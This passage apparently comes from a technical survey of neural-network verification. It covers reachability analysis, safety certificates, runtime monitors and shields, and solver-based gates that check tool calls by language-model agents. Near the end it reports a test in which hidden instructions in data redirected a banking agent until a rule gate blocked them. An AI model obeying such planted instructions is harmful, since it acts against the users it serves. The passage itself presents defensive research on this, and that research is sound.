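NeuralSAT's developers have also published a method for generating and checking proofs. VNN-COMP does not yet require checkable proofs, although the organisers name this as a longer-term goal. Until then, anyone who relies on one of α,β-CROWN's 1,982 proofs has to trust a large program that runs floating-point calculations on a GPU.

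### The distance to language models

The vision transformers in the competition have about 70,000 parameters, and the best tools apart from ACT left more than a third of the tasks on them unsolved. Current language models are also transformers, but the largest ones with published weights have dozens of layers and at least a trillion parameters, more than ten million times as many. Parameter count is a poor measure of difficulty, but language models also have far more layers and attention operations, the features that make the small transformers hard to verify. Ladner and colleagues cite ZonoGPT, a 2026 proposal by NeuralSAT's developers for verifying larger transformers.

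The competition benchmark that comes closest to language is safeNLP. Its designers collected sentences, such as questions asking a chatbot whether it is human, and generated variants with the same meaning. A language model converted each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. For each group of variants, the designers then drew the smallest box that contains all their numbers. The verifier has to prove that a small classifier recognises everything in the box as the same kind of question.

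α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 1,080 tasks. They proved 418 properties and found counterexamples for the other 662, even though the designers had trained the classifiers to resist such errors. The proofs cover a classifier with about 4,000 parameters, and the language model that produces the 30 numbers lies outside them. If a user phrases the question in a new way, nothing guarantees that the language model will place it inside the box.

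## Neural controllers in a closed loop with a physical system

VNN-COMP tasks concern a single evaluation of a network. A controller evaluates its network repeatedly, and each action changes the next input, so the machine can be unsafe even if every output satisfies a rule.

Suppose a cart should stay near position 0 on a track. In each step, the controller reads the position x and moves the cart by u, so the next position is x′ = x + u. A verifier might prove that the network always moves the cart in the direction of 0. A network that computes u = −2.5x has this property, but a cart that starts at 1 goes to −1.5, 2.25 and then −3.375, and soon leaves the track.

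In *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, Fink, Adiego and colleagues distinguish claims about the network alone from claims about the closed loop. Whether a cooling-tower network can ever choose a fan speed in a given range depends only on the network. Checking the requirement that a temperature never exceeds 60 °C also takes a model of how the plant responds.

### Reachable sets

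The reachable set at step t contains every state that the machine can be in after t steps, given all its permitted starting states. Computing it exactly is usually impossible for a neural controller and a non-linear machine, so tools compute a larger set that certainly contains it:

1. Start with the set of permitted starting states.
2. Bound the network's outputs for all states in the current set.
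3. Bound the machine's movement until the next control decision, while it holds the chosen output.
4. Compare the result with the forbidden states, then use it as the starting set for the next step.

If none of these enlarged sets contains a forbidden state, the machine is safe for the time they cover. If one does, the enlargement may have caused a false alarm, so the result is "unknown".

The enlargement can quickly make the result useless. Let the cart's network compute u = −0.5x, with x between −1 and 1. The output u then lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A tool that adds the two ranges concludes that x′ lies between −1.5 and 1.5. In fact x′ = x − 0.5x = 0.5x, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The tool has allowed for a cart at position 1 that receives the command meant for position −1. The error grows with every step:

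| Steps | True range | Range if u is treated as independent of x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±1.5 |
| 2 | ±0.25 | ±2.25 |
| 5 | ±0.03 | ±7.6 |
| 10 | ±0.001 | ±57.7 |

The cart settles at the centre, but according to the calculation it may be far off the track. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that early tools for closed loops often had large errors of this sort.

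Keeping u as an expression in x solves this problem. For a real network, bound propagation might show that u lies between −0.5x − 0.1 and −0.5x + 0.1. Adding x gives 0.5x − 0.1 ≤ x′ ≤ 0.5x + 0.1, so x′ lies between −0.6 and 0.6. The next ranges are ±0.4, ±0.3 and ±0.25, approaching ±0.2 instead of growing.

The shape a tool uses to store sets of states also affects its precision. If the tool stores each set as a box with sides parallel to the axes, and the machine's movement rotates a square of states by 45 degrees, the new box needs sides 1.41 times as long. After eight such rotations the true square is back where it started, but the box has sides 16 times as long. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, uses more flexible shapes called polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach, which builds on α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds for the network with Taylor models for the machine, which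 are polynomials with an added error range. Tools can also divide the starting states into smaller sets and analyse each one separately.

### The 2026 competition for closed loops

ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that verify physical systems under computer control, has a category for neural controllers. In 2026 four tools entered: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe their results on 12 benchmarks. The last column below combines the verdicts of all the tools:

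| Benchmark | State variables | Time covered | Control steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 6 | 5 s | 50 | Proved |
| Cart with a rotating weight, three controllers | 4 | 20 s or 5 s | 20 or 10 | Proved for all three |
| Simple car steering to a target | 4 | 10 s | 50 | Proved |
| Aircraft collision avoidance, eight cases | 3, plus the last advice | 10 s | 10 | Three proved, five refuted |
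| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | 20 | Proved |
| Double pendulum, two controllers | 4 | 1 s or 0.4 s | 20 | One proved, one refuted |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | 20 | Refuted |
| Attitude of a rotating body | 6 | 3 s | 30 | Proved |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 50 | Proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | 40 | Unsolved |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, two controllers | 4 | 6 s | 30 | Proved for both |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s | 500 | Proved only for a smaller set of starting states |

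The networks are small compared with those in VNN-COMP. The quadrotor controller has three hidden layers of 64 neurons, the docking spacecraft controller has two of 256, and no network has more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers.

Of the 23 cases, CROWN-Reach settled 21, CORA 20, JuliaReach 15 and immrax 6. CORA also proved the pole-balancing property with the range of each starting value reduced to 40 percent of its original size. That benchmark has ten times as many control steps as any other, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent steps make the enclosures too loose.

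The docking spacecraft must obey a speed limit that rises with its distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the tools' failure to this non-linear rule. The margin is also thin. At the nearest and fastest starting point, the speed is already 0.396 and the limit is about 0.403, so a small overestimate is enough to make the proof fail. JuliaReach succeeded with the starting speeds halved.

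The tools also differed in precision on the quadrotor. CORA proved the property in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes and divided the starting states into 1,024 sets. JuliaReach could prove it only by shrinking each starting range to a hundredth of its size.

The way a network is trained can make it much easier to verify. The obstacle-avoiding robot has two controllers of the same size, one with standard training and one trained on sets of states instead of single points. CORA took 412 seconds for the standard controller and 2.3 seconds for the set-trained one.

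The aircraft benchmark shows how much a closed-loop result depends on what happens outside the network. Its networks advise a pilot once a second, and the pilot can follow most advice with any of several accelerations. For a starting descent rate of 22.5 feet per second, the tools proved that the aircraft stay apart if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but found a near collision if the pilot always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer together. The proof does not cover a pilot who varies the response.

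The verdict can also depend on how often the controller acts. The immrax tool models the network as reacting continuously, whereas the benchmark controllers act only at fixed intervals. In immrax's continuous model, the single pendulum violates its property, which the other three tools proved for a controller that acts every 0.05 seconds. For the rotating body, the report's table lists immrax's result as a violation, but the text describes it as a proof.

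The 2025 competition used the same 12 benchmarks. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists five participating tools, the four from 2026 and NNV. Those four solved essentially the same cases in both years. The main change was in speed, with JuliaReach's time for one double-pendulum proof falling from 40 minutes to 14.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes CLIPPER, a newer tool that applies the branch-and-bound method of network verifiers to the whole loop. CLIPPER can split the range of a neuron or a state at any time step. It normally stores a box after each step, but when that box is too loose, it expresses later states in terms of the starting state, which keeps the connections between steps. On 12 tasks from the 2025 competition, CLIPPER proved six of the eight properties that hold, and CORA proved five.

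These tasks used a simplified version of the physics that models the machine only at discrete time steps, so the proofs don't cover what happens between steps. No tool in the comparison solved the quadrotor task, although CORA had proved the continuous-time version in the competition.

All these proofs are about equations, which may describe the real machine poorly. The airplane benchmark, for example, sets the mass, gravity and the three main moments of inertia to 1. The proofs also cover only a limited time. All four tools showed that the car keeps its distance for five seconds after the car in front brakes, but their proofs don't cover what happens after that.

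### Certificates for unlimited time

Sometimes a reachable set is enough to prove a property for unlimited time. The cart's range shrank from ±1 to ±0.6 in one step. The new range lies inside the old one, so the cart can never leave ±1. A certificate generalises this argument. It is a function of the state that satisfies conditions that imply the property.

A barrier function h proves safety. For a machine that moves in steps, it must satisfy three conditions:

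- h(x) ≥ 0 for every starting state x.
- h(x) < 0 for every forbidden state x.
- If h(x) ≥ 0, then h(x′) ≥ 0 for the next state x′.

This is the same induction that Z3 uses for control logic. For the cart, h(x) = 1 − x² works because it is negative outside ±1. From any position inside, the next position lies within ±0.6, so h(x′) is at least 0.64.

A machine that moves continuously has no next state, so the last condition concerns the rate at which h changes. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, require this rate to be at least −αh(x) for some positive number α, wherever h(x) ≥ 0. The limit on how fast h can fall tightens as h nears zero, and at zero h cannot fall.

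A Lyapunov function V proves that the machine settles at a target state. It resembles a store of energy that drains away:

- V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else.
- V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for some fixed κ between 0 and 1.

If the cart's network computes exactly u = −0.5x, then V(x) = x² satisfies both conditions, because V(x′) = (0.5x)² = 0.25V(x). With an error of up to 0.1 in each command, the second condition fails close to the centre, where a cart at 0.1 may move to 0.15. It still holds beyond ±0.25, where V falls by at least 19 percent per step. A cart within ±0.25 stays there, because its next position is within ±0.225. The cart therefore reaches the middle region and remains in it. Li and colleagues also exclude a small region around the target when they verify continuous systems.

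To check a Lyapunov function, an engineer chooses a box of states and a limit ρ. The solver must then prove that every state x in the box satisfies this condition:

V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x′ lies in the box.

The first alternative exempts states outside the region the engineer wants to certify. The condition must also require x′ to lie in the box, because the solver checks nothing outside it. If the condition holds, every run that starts in the box with V below ρ stays there and converges to the target.

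α,β-CROWN treats the network, the equations of motion and V as one large function and checks the condition by branch-and-bound. An SMT solver such as Z3 can check it too, but Li and colleagues, whose team develops α,β-CROWN, write that such solvers scale poorly here because they make little use of graphics processors.

Finding a suitable function is the harder task. Engineers often design Lyapunov functions by hand from the physics of the machine. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes a method that trains a second neural network to serve as the certificate. Training uses only sample states, but an SMT solver then checks the conditions for all states, so the proof does not rely on the training being correct. If the solver finds a violation, the engineer can add it to the samples and train again.

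The search for a certificate can fail even when the machine is safe. Fink and colleagues call constructing certificates for large non-linear networks an open research problem.

### Joining a network proof to a system proof

Some machines need arguments that no automatic tool can find. An engineer can then write the proof about the machine in a theorem prover and leave only the network to a specialised verifier. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, split the task into two claims:

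- The network satisfies a condition ψ.
- Any controller that satisfies ψ keeps the machine safe.

Their main example is a car in a crosswind. In each time step the wind changes by at most 1, and the sensor misjudges the car's distance from the centre line by at most 0.25. The network receives the current reading s and the previous reading r, and its output N changes the car's sideways velocity. The condition ψ is:

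if s and r both lie within ±3.25, then |N + 2s − r| < 1.25.

The condition says that the network must roughly compute r − 2s. Its purpose becomes clear from the equations of motion. The car's next position is its current position plus its new velocity and the new wind. If N equals r − 2s plus an error d, the car's old positions, velocity and wind all cancel out, and what remains is

next position = d + change in wind − 2 × current sensor error + previous sensor error.

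The absolute value of this sum is less than 1.25 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 3. The next sensor reading is therefore within ±3.25, so ψ applies again at the next step. By induction, a car that starts at rest on the centre line in still air always stays within 3 units of it.

The verifier Marabou can check ψ without a model of the car or the wind, and the theorem prover does not need the network's weights. Vehicle, the researchers' language, translates a single statement of ψ for both tools. Earlier work had joined such proofs on paper, where the two versions of the condition could differ. Vehicle now supports four theorem provers, Rocq, Isabelle, Agda and Imandra, and the researchers proved the car's safety in each. They also used Rocq to prove that a medical device with a neural controller stays safe for unlimited time. The device's model, unlike the car's, uses continuous equations of motion.

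The approach depends on finding a condition ψ that is strong enough for the safety proof and that the network satisfies. Daggitt and colleagues can also use ψ in training, which makes the network more likely to satisfy it.

An existing conventional controller can supply the condition to verify. Attala (2023), in *Verification of RoboChart Models with Neural Network Components*, studies a Segway robot balanced by a PID controller, a standard formula that computes a correction from the measured error. Attala replaces this controller with a neural network and sets out to prove that the new software's outputs differ from the old software's by at most a constant ε. The method uses Isabelle for the software and Marabou for the network.

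Engineers who trust the old controller do not have to write a new specification for the network. But being close to the old controller is enough only if the machine tolerates an error of ε in every cycle. The cart tolerates an error of 0.1 per step when the old controller computes −0.5x, because the accumulated error never exceeds 0.2. If the old controller left a well-placed cart where it was, the same error could move the cart by 10 units in 100 steps.

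## Verified logic around an unverified neural component

The proof about the car in a crosswind needed a verifier to check one condition on the network. If the logic around a network is strict enough, engineers don't need such a condition. They model the network as a component that may return any output its format allows, and prove that the surrounding logic keeps the machine safe for every such output. The proof does not depend on the network's size or weights, so it stays valid when the team retrains the network. Engineers then need SPIN, TLA+ and Z3 to check only rules that people wrote.

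### A network that may return anything

The heater model already treats its sensor this way, because Promela's `do` loop lets any reading follow any other. A network that tells a car to brake, hold its speed or accelerate becomes a process with three options. Suppose an obstacle is near, so the car has to brake, and a monitor checks each command before passing it on:

```
mtype = { brake, hold, accelerate };
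mtype command = hold;
mtype applied = brake;       /* what the car actually does */

active proctype network()
{
    do
    :: command = brake
    :: command = hold
    :: command = accelerate
    od
}

active proctype monitor()
{
    do
    :: if
       :: command == brake -> applied = command
       :: else -> applied = brake
       fi;
       assert(applied == brake)
    od
}
```

The monitor passes on a brake command and replaces anything else with `brake`. The assertion can still fail:

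1. The network writes `brake`.
2. The monitor finds `brake` and approves it.
3. The network writes `accelerate`.
4. The monitor copies the command, which is now `accelerate`.

The fault is that the monitor reads the shared variable twice. The programmer can fix it by making the monitor copy the command into a private variable, then check and apply the copy. Tests with a well-trained network might never reveal the fault, because such a network rarely switches from braking to accelerating within a few microseconds. SPIN finds it because the model allows the command to change at any moment.

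SPIN and TLA+ suit the parts of the logic that depend on the order of events, such as mode changes, timeouts and handovers. In TLA+, the formula `\E c \in Commands : command' = c` describes a network that may choose any command. A designer might require that whenever the car asks its driver to take over, it eventually ends up under the driver's control or at a standstill. The model also lets the driver do anything, including never answering, so TLC will report a violation unless the design contains a timeout that stops the car.

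### The condition that admits a command

Z3 is better suited to the numerical question of when an obstacle counts as near. A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If each command lasts half a second before the monitor can change it, the car covers another 10 metres first. The monitor therefore has to brake if a stationary obstacle is less than 50 metres away.

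That figure assumes that the car holds its speed during the half-second. For other commands, let d be the distance to the obstacle and v the speed. The car can still stop if d ≥ v²/10. If the network asks for an acceleration a, then half a second later

v′ = v + 0.5a and d′ = d − 0.5v − 0.125a.

The monitor admits the command if d′ ≥ v′²/10 and v′ is not negative. Otherwise it brakes fully. At 20 m/s this gives:

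| Network's command | Distance covered in half a second | Distance then needed to stop | Smallest d at which the car has room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 10.25 m | 44.1 m | 54.35 m |
| Hold speed | 10 m | 40 m | 50 m |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 9.75 m | 36.1 m | 45.85 m |
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 9.375 m | 30.625 m | 40 m |

To prove that the monitor works, an engineer can ask Z3 for a step that starts with enough room to stop and ends without it:

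```
(declare-const d Real)    ; distance to the obstacle
(declare-const v Real)    ; speed
(declare-const a Real)    ; the network's command, unconstrained

(define-fun can-stop ((x Real) (s Real)) Bool
    (>= (* 10 x) (* s s)))
(define-fun speed ((c Real)) Real (+ v (* 0.5 c)))
(define-fun dist ((c Real)) Real (- d (* 0.5 v) (* 0.125 c)))
(define-fun applied () Real
    (ite (and (>= (speed a) 0) (can-stop (dist a) (speed a)))
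         a (- 5.0)))

(assert (and (>= v 2.5) (can-stop d v)))
(assert (not (can-stop (dist applied) (speed applied))))
(check-sat)
```

The constraints are unsatisfiable even though `a` can be any number. If the monitor admits the command, the car still has room to stop, because that is the condition for admitting it. If the monitor brakes instead and the car is moving at 2.5 m/s or more, the distance to the obstacle and the distance needed to stop both shrink by 0.5v − 0.625 metres, so the margin stays the same. Below 2.5 m/s, full braking stops the car within the half-second, after v²/10 metres, so it has room too. By induction, a car that starts with enough room never hits the obstacle.

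The proof assumes that the brakes deliver 5 m/s², that the obstacle does not move towards the car, and that d is the true distance. Cautious assumptions reduce performance. If an engineer assumes only 3 m/s² because the road may be wet, then even when the road is dry, the car needs almost 77 metres instead of 50 at 20 m/s.

### The simplex architecture

The car's monitor is a small example of the simplex architecture. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes the general form, in which two controllers run in parallel. One offers high performance and may contain neural networks, while the other is simpler and built with conservative methods. The designer defines a safe region of states and, inside it, a recovery region from which the simple controller can always keep the machine safe. When the machine reaches the edge of the recovery region, the simple controller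 takes over. For the car, the recovery region is d ≥ v²/10 and the simple controller is full braking.

Jackson and colleagues cite the Boeing 777 as an example of a simpler controller overseeing a complex one. Its main flight controller is highly optimised, and a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747 keeps the aircraft within that design's limits. They do not report how often the secondary controller has intervened, so the example shows that a manufacturer relied on this arrangement but not how much it helped.

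The architecture needs a fallback that is itself safe. A car can usually stop, though this is dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway, and an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. For a machine with complicated movements, finding the recovery region can be as hard as finding a barrier function.

Monitors can also expose wrong assumptions about the hardware. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a robot arm for capturing space debris, with 20 formal requirements covering matters such as collision avoidance and grasping force. Researchers checked the requirements with Dafny and with runtime monitors, both in simulation and on a physical test rig. The monitors detected faults the researchers injected. The tests also revealed requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation but conflicted with the real hardware's limits. Because the researchers chose the faults, the result does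 not show what share of unexpected faults the monitors would catch.

### When a network measures the distance

The car's monitor has only a measurement of the distance d. If the measurement is never more than 2 metres too high, the monitor can subtract 2 metres and the proof still holds. But nobody has proved such a limit for a neural network that estimates the distance from a camera image.

Suppose the network reports 80 metres when a pedestrian is 30 metres away, and reports the correct distance half a second later. The monitor first lets the car hold its speed of 20 m/s. When the car starts braking at 5 m/s², only 20 metres remain, and it hits the pedestrian at √(20² − 2 × 5 × 20) ≈ 14 m/s, or about 50 km/h. The monitor follows its rule at every step, and Z3's proof is still correct.

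The simplex architecture does not solve this problem. Jackson and colleagues point out that it normally duplicates the controller but not the perception system, which turns raw sensor data into distances and objects. Perception therefore stays in the trusted base, the part of a system that has to work for the safety argument to hold.

Verifying the perception network would require a specification such as "for every image that shows a pedestrian, the network reports one". A verifier can check this only if someone writes "shows a pedestrian" as a formula over pixel values, which nobody can do. That is why engineers train a network for the task. The image tasks in VNN-COMP avoid this problem by starting from labelled images, and ACAS Xu avoids it because its inputs are measurements instead of pixels.

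An engineer might instead give the monitor its own, simpler perception. Jackson and colleagues argue that such a monitor cannot have three necessary properties at once:

- **Verifiable:** it is simple enough for a proof or exhaustive testing.
- **Tolerant:** it intervenes only when the proposed action is a real risk.
- **Sensitive:** it prevents accidents across a wide range of normal conditions.

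Automatic emergency braking is not sensitive enough, because it may act too late to prevent a collision. A monitor that uses the car's full perception system can be both tolerant and sensitive, but it is too complex to verify. This argument is a judgement about current technology, not a theorem.

Snow illustrates the conflict for LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. A simple monitor could brake whenever at least 10 percent of the beams return from nearby, but it would then miss a motorcycle that blocks fewer beams. With a much lower threshold, it would brake for snowflakes.

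### Certified control

Jackson and colleagues propose certified control, in which the main controller does the difficult interpretation but must supply evidence that a simple monitor can check. Like Z3's certificates for `unsat`, this relies on checking an answer being easier than finding one.

In their example, the controller filters out the snowflakes and selects LiDAR points that show a clear path. Each point is evidence that nothing blocked the beam between the sensor and the point. The sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the controller can leave points out but cannot invent them. The monitor then checks that:

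- every point is at least one stopping distance away
- the points extend across the whole width and height of the lane
- the gaps between neighbouring points do not exceed fixed limits

For instance, if the largest permitted gaps are 10 centimetres horizontally and 20 centimetres vertically, an obstacle that is both wider and taller than this must block at least one beam, so it cannot be hidden within the stopping distance. The researchers used Z3 to check this argument for up to 100 points and proved by hand that the monitor's code performs the checks correctly.

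The monitor has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller functions that produce the certificate. Most of those lines belong to two general-purpose libraries, and only 98 were written to generate certificates. The comparison is still fair, because an error in a library could also mislead a conventional monitor that used it.

The researchers tested the system on a one-tenth-scale model car. With confetti standing in for snow, the monitor accepted certificates for a clear path. They then altered the controller so that it wrongly filtered out plastic cables, which represented fallen branches. The missing points left gaps, so the monitor rejected the certificate. These tests show that the method can work, but they do not measure how often it fails on a road.

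The guarantee covers only the size and shape of obstacles. A paper bag and a rock can leave the same gap in the points, and a tall, very thin object may fit between the points. If a fault in the controller produces a poor certificate, the car brakes unnecessarily. The guarantee also assumes that the sensor and brakes work correctly. The method needs a controller that bases its decisions on evidence a short program can check. A single network that turns images directly into steering commands does not provide such evidence.

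### Statistical tests and independent sensors

Engineers can also treat the accuracy of perception as an assumption and test it. If a team compares the measured and true distances in n randomly chosen situations and finds no error above 2 metres, it can be 95 percent confident that such errors occur in fewer than about 3/n of situations. With 3,000 situations, the limit is one in 1,000. A monitor that reads the distance twice a second takes 7,200 readings an hour, so this limit would still allow about seven large errors an hour.

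Testing the whole car has the same problem on a larger scale. Jackson and colleagues cite an estimate that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95 percent confidence that their fatality rate is lower than human drivers'. They add that any change to the code invalidates the evidence. A team that retrains its network can therefore keep the proof about the monitor but must repeat the statistical tests.

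A second sensor can reduce the number of tests needed. If a camera and a radar each overestimate the distance in one of 1,000 situations, and their errors are independent, both do so in only one of a million. A monitor that uses the smaller of the two distances fails only when both are too high. But it also brakes whenever either sensor wrongly reports an obstacle, so false alarms become more frequent. The one-in-a-million figure assumes independent errors, and that assumption fails if the same heavy rain or faulty clock affects both sensors.

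Certified control can also use an additional sensor. Jackson and colleagues suggest that the controller could specify where to take readings, and the monitor could then take them with its own sensor.

### Shields

In reinforcement learning, a network tries actions and adjusts its weights according to the rewards it receives. A shield is a monitor that limits it to safe actions, usually both during and after training. Engineers do not have to find the admission rule themselves, because a program can compute it from a finite model of the machine and its surroundings:

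1. Start with all states that are not accidents.
2. Remove every state in which each available action might lead to an accident or to a state already removed.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

In the remaining states, the shield permits every action that is certain to lead to a remaining state. Suppose a car moves along a row of cells. In each step, it can change its speed by at most one cell per step, and it then moves at the new speed. With no free cells ahead and a speed of 2, the car has to move at least one cell and crashes, so the first round removes this state. With two free cells and a speed of 3, the car can avoid an immediate crash only by slowing to 2, which leads to the state just removed, so the second round removes this state too. With three free cells and a speed of 3, the car can slow to 2, then 1, then 0, so the state remains.

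A shield intervenes as rarely as the model allows, but computing it suffers from state explosion, and its guarantee covers only the model. If the shield blocks every dangerous action during training, the network may never learn to avoid such actions itself, and engineers cannot safely remove the shield afterwards. The shield's warnings are also only as accurate as the measurements used to determine the machine's state.

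### Written rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent calls tools to carry out tasks, such as a function that cancels a flight. Researchers can run hundreds of these tasks without endangering anyone, which lets them measure what a gate blocks and how much it hinders the agent. *MENTOR* (2026) applies shielding to these agents and uses Z3 for rules about the arguments of a call, such as which flight an agent may book.

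Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, used Z3 to check tool calls by an airline's customer-service agent, on a benchmark with 50 tasks, 13 tools and a 1,242-word policy. Before each call that the policy restricts, a language model extracts the relevant facts from the conversation. Z3 then checks whether the facts, the rules and permission for the call can all be true together. If they cannot, the system blocks the call and reports the conflicting constraints to the agent, which may revise its plan up to three times.

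With the solver, the share of the agent's data-changing calls that were invalid fell from about half to 29 percent. The agent also made fewer correct calls, and overall success improved only slightly. Consistency improved more clearly. As the number of attempts rose from one to four, the probability of succeeding in all of them fell by 26 percent with the solver and by 40 percent without it.

The remaining 29 percent is too high for safety-critical use. One weakness is that a language model supplies the facts, so Z3 depends on it much as the car's monitor depends on its camera. Translating the policy into formulas caused further errors. Suppose the only rule is that customers may cancel within 24 hours of booking. An automatic translation might produce:

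```
(assert (=> (<= hours 24) may-cancel))
```

This rule allows cancellation within 24 hours but doesn't restrict later requests. For a request made after 30 hours, Z3 can still set `may-cancel` to true, so it returns `sat` and the call goes ahead. The correct rule uses `=` instead of `=>`, which makes the two conditions equivalent. Winston and colleagues found this kind of error in an automatically generated policy and had to repair the rules by hand.

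**Facts from records.** Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe Agent-C, which also uses Z3 but takes its facts from the record of earlier tool calls and from the company's database. One rule says that an agent must identify a customer before opening an order, and that the order must belong to that customer. Agent-C admits a call only if Z3 returns `sat`, so it also rejects the call if Z3 runs out of time. The results for two models from 2025 were:

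| Model and task | Tasks without a rule violation, before → after | Tasks completed without a violation, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |

With a smaller open-weight model, the average task took 480 seconds instead of 333. The 100 percent figures show that Agent-C enforces the formal rules, but not that the rules are complete. More than half of the airline tasks still failed.

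**Planning before acting.** A blocked call can leave a task half finished, for example if the agent has cancelled one flight and is not allowed to book another. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the agent write a plan first and checks it with Dafny. This check would reject a cancellation plan that doesn't check whether the customer has already flown part of the journey. A runtime monitor still checks every call, because the agent may depart from the plan. In 207 tasks with four language models, no run violated the formal rules, while the other methods reached at most 93 percent conformance. Task success was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than with the best alternative.

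In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model extract rules from written policies and found that some of the rules blocked too much. The instruction to identify the user before any action became a rule that also blocked the tools for identifying users, so no conversation could proceed. Another rule required the customer's approval for eight tools that only read information. Of 79 candidate rules for an airline, only 10 passed the automatic checks.

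The final gate uses no solver and decides within microseconds. It reduced violations from 66.3 to 2.6 percent of the airline agent's data-changing calls, and the number of such calls fell from 353 to 116. In a separate test with a banking agent, attackers hid instructions in the data the agent read. The gate reduced the success rate of these attacks from 46.5 percent to zero, but the agent's success rate on ordinary banking tasks fell from 79.2 to 70.8 percent. One rule allowed payments only to accounts the user had named or paid before, so the gate blocked payment of a genuine bill from a new payee.

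### What standards ask of learned components

Aviation authorities are still writing the rules for components that learn from data. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has published guidance for systems that assist people or work with them. The agency asks for "learning assurance", meaning evidence that a team has developed a learned component properly, and for explanations that the component's users can understand. According to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, the current second issue of the guidance dates from March 2024. In a paper presented to aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) mentions a proposed third issue.

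Developers also have to define the component's operating conditions and use that definition to select and prepare their data. For the car, the definition might list speeds, weather and types of road. The team would also use it to record where it has tested its assumption about distance errors. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA sets objectives for this work but no regulatory guidelines name the tools or methods. A team that relies on a monitor proved with Z3 therefore has to justify that choice itself.

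EASA has also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply these specifications to individual areas of aviation. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (September 2026) described the agency as still moving towards such requirements.

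The main industry standard, which covers the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning, is also unfinished. The engineering organisations SAE International and EUROCAE are writing it as ARP6983 and ED-324. Their joint committee dates from 2019, and they released a draft for comment in August 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) then gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. An analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027, so a shielded controller that learned by trial and error may need additional guidance.

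ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles in December 2024. It supplements ISO 26262 and covers the safety of AI components from their requirements and training data to their monitoring in use. Manufacturers who follow it give a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. As a publicly available specification, it has a lower status than a full ISO standard.
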